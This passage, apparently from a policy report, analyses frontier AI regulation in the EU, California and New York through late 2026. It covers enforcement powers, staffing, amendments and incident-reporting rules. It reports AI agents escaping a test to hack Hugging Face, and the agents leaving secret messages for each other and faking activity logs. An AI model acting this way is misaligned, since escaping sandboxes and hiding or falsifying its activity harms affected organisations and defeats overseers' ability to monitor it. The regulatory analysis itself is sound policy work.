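*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta signed none of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Both companies must still obey the act, so their refusals weaken the Commission's oversight less than a refusal to join the White House Accord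 would weaken Washington's.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's department for digital technology, Directorate-General Connect. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, before the act became law, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*. Euronews (2024) called it a restructuring of an existing AI unit, under Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official since 1997.

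The office has none of the protections from political pressure that American agencies often get. It has no board, its head has no protected term, and its money comes from the EU budget. Commissioners, whom national governments nominate, are responsible for its decisions. But the act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission as a whole, so a future Commission could rename the office or merge it into another unit, while only new legislation could take the powers away.

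The larger danger is that a future Commission keeps the powers but doesn't use them. The act makes the Commission the only enforcer of the model rules, and national authorities can only ask it to act. No one could step in for the AI Office the way state attorneys general can for the CFPB.

Fewer than 50 people at the AI Office do its technical work, though counts differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

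The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, describes the expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that the posts depend on the 2027 budget. The office has also struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had no head of safety or lead scientific adviser well after its launch. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is now the lead scientific adviser.

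In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 outside experts to the scientific panel for renewable two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on which models to classify as systemic risks and how to evaluate them, but they can't order a developer to do anything.

Employees of model providers can also report violations to the office anonymously, and a business that builds on someone else's model can complain about the provider. The general complaints tool for the public does not accept complaints about the model duties (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026), so a member of the public who suspects that a developer skipped its risk assessment has no direct way to report it.

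### The first four months of enforcement

Since its powers over model providers took effect in August, the Commission has used only the mildest of them.

| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | None announced |
| Require changes, or restrict or recall a model | 93 | None announced |
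| Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 101 | None |

The office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv had reported the requests by the 26th in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can face the maximum fine in the table.

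Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure is probably the total for both groups. The recipients included Chinese companies.

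According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the safety questions covered how developers use outside experts to test models, how they monitor models after release, and how they secure them, including whether they run them in environments the models can't break out of. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office.

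In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' accounts of their models.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions about these incidents, according to Virkkunen in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder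 to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents have been doing. This limits any incident-reporting duty, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

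The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. The Commission has spent over three months asking questions, but its process is far more predictable for developers. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, how it chooses independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These steps make a sudden or politically motivated order less likely, but they would also slow the Commission down if a dangerous model were already in use.

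### Whether the act reaches a test

The outcome of the planned cases may depend on an exemption. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites therefore think the act does not cover the incidents.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the *development* of their models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. The lawyers can reply that the exemption limits the whole act, including Article 55. The text supports both readings, and only the EU's courts can settle which is correct.

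Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to call the test pre-market research, which may also help the Commission.

If the Commission loses, the act will leave a large gap in its coverage of unreleased models. Developers test these models with fewer safeguards and increasingly use them for their own research, so some of the most serious accidents may happen before release. The Commission can change only certain details of the law by delegated act, and the exemption is not among them, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law to close the gap.

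### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act once in 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start. The regulation postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to a summary on Mondaq.

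Besides the delay, the regulation moved most machinery from the act's direct requirements to the EU's existing machinery law and softened a duty to train staff in using AI. But it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and it expanded the AI Office's role. The office alone now oversees AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. It can inspect company premises when overseeing these systems.

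One explanation for the different treatment is the number of firms affected. The high-risk rules reach banks, employers, hospitals, schools and manufacturers in every member state. The safety questions in August went to about ten companies, most of them foreign. This resembles the politics of the $50 billion line, where dozens of regional banks could each find a sympathetic legislator. Still, a small group of firms can be powerful, especially when it includes some of the world's richest companies and has an American president's support.

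Another explanation is that the model duties had already applied for a year. Developers had written their documentation and signed the code, so a delay would have saved them little and rewarded those who had prepared least. This fits Patashnik's argument about sunk investment, but it can't be the full explanation. The Commission's power to fine model providers was due to start only in August 2026, and legislators did not postpone it, even though doing so would not have wasted any of the developers' work.

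Missing technical standards best explain the delay. The high-risk duties use broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies expected to follow detailed standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Those standards were late, which left manufacturers unsure what to build, and the Commission cited this lateness as a main reason for proposing the postponement in November 2025. Model developers already had the Code of Practice, which served the same purpose and did not require consensus among standards bodies.

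However, late standards justify only a later date, not a lighter regime for machinery. Lobbying by established industry is the more likely cause of the lighter regime. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the act's main duties began. The Commission refused, and the model duties started on time, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Industry pressure seems to have succeeded mainly where companies could also point to a practical problem. More general worries about Europe's competitiveness helped them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

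Events also made it harder to argue for weaker frontier rules. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack days before the amendments took effect.

The episode is moderate evidence that the model rules are durable. They survived a revision that changed much of the surrounding law, but the Commission had never proposed to postpone them, so their supporters did not have to defeat a delay. The rules have not yet been tested by a change in the Commission's leadership, because Ursula von der Leyen has been president since before it proposed the act. They also have not been tested in court through a challenge to a fine or order, because the Commission has issued none under them.

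### Too cautious or too heavy

Most of the recent criticism is that the office does too little. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wants the office to focus its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models, and to act before a major accident.

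Uuk describes a November open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the EU needs the means to check providers' claims about training compute and test results, because the heaviest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. This seems the strongest of the criticisms. The office can compare a developer's answers with its published framework, but it can't tell whether the answers are true without running its own tests.

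Thirty-eight safety staff for about ten companies is nearly four per company, so staffing is less inadequate than it first appears. But these staff also write guidance and follow the technology, and one serious evaluation could occupy several of them for months. Access may be a bigger constraint than staffing. Before August the Commission could only ask to see a model, and Anthropic told it that sharing Mythos required American permission. Developers now have a legal duty to provide access, but if the US government again barred foreigners from using a model, its developer might be unable to obey both the US and the EU.

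A Commission official defended its pace to Soares by saying that it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission also has good reason to build cases carefully. After more than a decade of litigation, EU courts annulled its 2009 fine of 1.06 billion euros on Intel because of faults in its economic analysis. Losing the first case under the AI Act would damage the office more than a few months' delay. That is a reason to be patient about fines, but a much weaker reason to delay evaluating models, which the Commission can do without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

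Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the rules burden companies and slow Europe down. Meta and xAI made versions of this argument when the code appeared. It has some merit for a smaller European developer such as Mistral, which must meet much the same duties as Google with far fewer people. It is weaker for the largest developers, most of which already publish safety frameworks and test for the same dangers. Virkkunen replies that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. That is plausible for companies that buy AI, since they gain documentation they could not otherwise demand, but the act has been in force too briefly for anyone to measure the effect.

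President Trump objects to EU fines because they fall on American companies. When the Commission announced an 890-million-euro fine on Google in July, under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price. Both companies facing the first AI Act proceedings are American. Von der Leyen and her fellow commissioners, who also handle trade with the United States, will have to approve any fine.

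## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

California's Legislature has passed two major bills on frontier AI, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have created an oversight board and regulated how developers train and release their models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. People often conclude from these outcomes that light disclosure duties can become law where a new agency can't.

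### The two bills side by side

According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required a developer to adopt a safety plan before training a model, include a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and placed duties on cloud companies that rent out computing power for training.

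Legislators scaled back SB 1047's oversight body before the bill reached Newsom. Early versions created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have collected developers' safety certifications and issued guidance. In August 2024, legislators removed the division and gave its remaining duties to a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, with nine members chosen by the governor and the Legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The board would mainly have approved changes to the compute threshold and audit rules.

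| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | New Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
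| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. A developer that spent $1 billion could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also included a duty of reasonable care, absent from SB 53, that would have given courts a clearer standard for deciding whether a developer was liable after a disaster.

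### The veto

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, and for not being based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

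Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing SB 1047, and did not criticise it. His stated objections are hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, and its revenue test puts the heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous specialised model is still exempt from them.

Industry pressure probably influenced the veto more than Newsom's message suggests. OpenAI and other large developers opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto, saying SB 1047 would have stifled innovation (CalChamber). Eight members of Congress from California, all Democrats like Newsom, had written to him opposing the bill and calling the risks hypothetical, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

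### The expert report

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* notes that one of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no bill. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers, who know most about their models, would publish how they manage the risks, while outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports would help others to check. Bommasani and colleagues thought existing regulators could deal with many of the problems that incident reports revealed, and did not call for a new agency.

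They also answered Newsom's demand for evidence by arguing that evidence should include experiments, modelling and history as well as harm that has already happened. From the evidence that emerged after the veto, TIME highlights Anthropic's statement that its Claude 4 models might help terrorists make biological weapons, and a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists.

The report barely covered liability. A critic argued in Tech Policy Press that this omission, and the report's publication more than halfway through the legislative year, would probably stall liability bills until at least 2026.

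### What SB 53 lost on the way

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. A July 2025 amendment added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* traces the audits to the expert group's advice on outside assessment. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

Then, on 5 September, a set of amendments narrowed the bill sharply. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing six days later, explains them as a response to "opposition concerns". Among other changes, the amendments

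- removed the audits;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let developers keep risk assessments of their internally used models out of public view.

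The committee did not attribute these cuts to particular opponents. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet all lobbied against the bill and said they preferred federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and included hypothetical scenarios. Newsom himself may have required some of the cuts. Wiener said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill Newsom would sign.

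Moe's account of how opponents help design agencies also applies to this bill. The change to the definition of an incident turned out to matter within a year.

### How SB 53 works

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report with each new or substantially changed model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in the "system card" that developers already publish with most new models.

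A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

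A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports through its cybersecurity centre. There are four kinds:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

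Only the deception category applies when no harm has occurred, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can take a serious concern to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. Employees can sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the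 same anyway. Other staff have only the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. The act sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

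California's Department of Justice told legislators that it could not enforce the law without new funding, and that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta, who runs the department, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

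### The first year

The leading developers already published safety frameworks before 2026, but SB 53 made it illegal for them to violate those frameworks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of violating the framework. It pointed out that the framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

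OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that this model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

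Outsiders could make the accusation only because the law made the framework public and binding, which is a real gain. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the test that determined whether it applied. A developer that wants to avoid such accusations can also write a vaguer framework next time.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a larger gap in the reporting rules. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

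The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. KQED also says that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but that test measured hacking. After the hearing, the evaluator METR published findings that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could argue that this was reportable deception, although it would have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office has since said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

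Wiener, who has an obvious interest in saying so, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text supports him. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. It is much harder to know whether audits or a shutdown duty would have prevented the attack.

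The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The state has few ways to find out, because SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a model or order a test. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and the outside researchers it invited. Mission Local reports that those researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

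*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, is much more positive about the law. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in a field where premature rules could entrench bad practice and delay could leave people exposed. But it also recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It lists basic choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

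The study draws on unusually close knowledge of the law, but it is not a neutral assessment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report and contributed to the study, now works for Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The study's account of the approach also describes the original plan better than the enacted law. Legislators removed the audits, so SB 53 relies mostly on trust in developers, with little verification.

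Some conservatives also defend disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this argument. The duty to publish a framework did not need updating afterwards, but the law's detailed definition of an incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

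### The attorney general turns to older law

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are general laws much older than SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

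Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But he also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring, secure its test environments and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its publishing or reporting duties. If Bonta wins, an old consumer law will have done more than SB 53, which was written for the AI industry, to change how a developer tests its models.

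### The November 2026 recommendations

In August, OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law, with compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation and tougher cybersecurity rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who warned that the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. This objection holds only if the new duties apply to smaller companies, and keeping the $500 million threshold for the new duties would exempt most start-ups.

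On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the measures under review had been in the bill he vetoed. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Four outside experts helped write them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

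The proposed changes would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and release. Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the announcement in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own.

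Several of these ideas restore what legislators removed in September 2025, and the shutdown order goes beyond SB 1047, which would have left the developer in control of a shutdown. None of them is law yet. The new Legislature first meets on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. Earlier in the autumn, Newsom signed two related laws, which create a framework for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405).

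### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

The Legislature treated the two bills almost identically. SB 1047 passed its last Senate vote by 30 to 9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records 29 to 8 for its successor. The outcomes differed because the governor vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Comparing the bills can't show how much the board influenced his decisions, because SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the audits, the duty of care and the larger penalties as well as the board. He had also vetoed SB 1047 even though amendments had already removed the Frontier Model Division.

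The amendments of September 2025 are better evidence, because the author, the governor and most of the opponents stayed the same. They removed audits by private firms, which would have judged developers' work, and a rule-making power that would have let the attorney general change developers' obligations. Neither provision required a new agency, and the amendments kept the duty to publish. California therefore offers good evidence that light duties pass more easily than heavy ones, but very little evidence that proposing a new agency is what causes a bill to fail.

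Politics had also changed. In 2024 Newsom could cite the work of the US AI Safety Institute, and he wrote that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Newsom's November recommendations strengthen this explanation because he now supports audits and a shutdown power, both of which he rejected two years ago. However, recommending these measures is easier than signing them into law, which would fall to another governor.

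Company support explains less, because Anthropic backed SB 53 but most of the other large developers did not. But opposition from start-up investors seems to have softened. A spokesman for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, said that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions and that its biggest danger was setting a precedent for states to lead on AI. The revenue threshold may have helped, because it exempts most of the companies that such firms invest in from the main duties.

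Newsom had also commissioned the report on which Wiener based SB 53, so a second veto would have been awkward. The report supported outside assessment, but the September amendments still removed the audits. Becerra's promised bill will face the same companies, and licensing auditors or ordering shutdowns would take technical staff that the Office of Emergency Services was not set up to employ. New York and Illinois, which borrowed much of SB 53, have already gone further on oversight and audits.

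## New York and Illinois: an office, a register and compulsory audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. At that stage the bill was much more like the vetoed SB 1047, and it banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* describes the lobbying that followed. The Chamber of Progress, the trade group that also opposed SB 53, said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, although it covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought some of the bill's main definitions were too broad or unclear.

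New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing changes with legislative leaders, who then pass them early the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul did the same with this bill, signing it on 19 December 2025 and complaining in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it.

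### What the amendment changed

The 2025 column below draws on Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* and, for the penalties, JD Supra. The 2026 column follows the amendment's text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; distilled models costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
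| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Release banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
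| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important change was the removal of the release ban. The 2025 bill required a developer to test a model and keep it off the market if the risk was "unreasonable", which the bill did not define. The amended act lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework.

Other changes widened the law. The amendments removed the $100 million cost floor, so a model above the compute threshold stays covered no matter how cheap computing becomes. The amended act also applies to smaller disasters, and it covers models that evade human control, which the 2025 definition of harm did not mention.

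The amendments further narrowed the act's coverage by dropping distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. If a company fine-tunes an existing frontier model, the amended act counts the original training compute as well. But a distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Most of the new text comes from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York left out California's whistleblower section, so employees there can rely only on New York's general retaliation law.

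New York also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, as did Illinois. California officials later decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition, so developers would probably not have to report a similar attack in 2027 in any of the three states. New York's 2025 bill had a broader list of incidents, which according to Jones Walker included unauthorised use of a model.

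New York can fix this more easily than California. The amended act lets its new office write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, while California's legislators removed a narrower rule-making power from SB 53. New York's courts limit what agencies can do by regulation, however. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks because the health board had made policy that only legislators could make. Developers could make the same argument against a rule requiring them to report incidents the legislature had left out.

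### An AI office in a financial regulator

The statute specifies only that the office is part of the Department of Financial Services, reports to its superintendent and implements the act. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Her announcement in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* describes a central body for digital safety in general that will start with frontier developers. Later tasks could therefore compete with AI work for staff.

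In September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Existing department staff were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for the act, to cover computer systems and a team whose final size the state has not given.

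The department supervises New York's banks and insurers. It already had staff who write regulations, hold hearings and bill companies for the cost of supervising them, whereas a new agency would start without them. Under the RAISE Act, large frontier developers must also pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the act. If the department divided the whole $10.4 million equally among ten developers, each would pay about $1 million. The legislature still has to approve the department's spending, so the office's money is less protected than the CFPB's was.

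Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, but that reputation rests on powers the office will not have over AI developers. A state bank needs the department's licence and has to admit its examiners, whereas the RAISE Act gives the office no express power to inspect a developer or test a model. The statute has the department assess only each developer's share of the costs, although the governor's statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* says the office "will assess large frontier developers".

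The department's experience with AI also comes mainly from banks and insurers that use it, and judging whether a safety framework makes sense takes different skills. In November Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate models and help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says the centre will have 80 researchers, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. The arrangement therefore gives nobody in New York access to an unreleased model.

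A statute requires the office to exist, which is one of the protections that Lewis found to matter most, but the office has few others. The superintendent serves at the governor's pleasure and the act sets no minimum staff, so a governor who disliked the law could leave the office nearly empty.

Enforcement is safer, because voters elect the attorney general separately. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on 17 November to lead enforcement of the act and other AI laws, and that the unit is still hiring lawyers. But her lawyers will depend partly on DIGIT for evidence, because developers send their reports there.

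### The register and the 72-hour report

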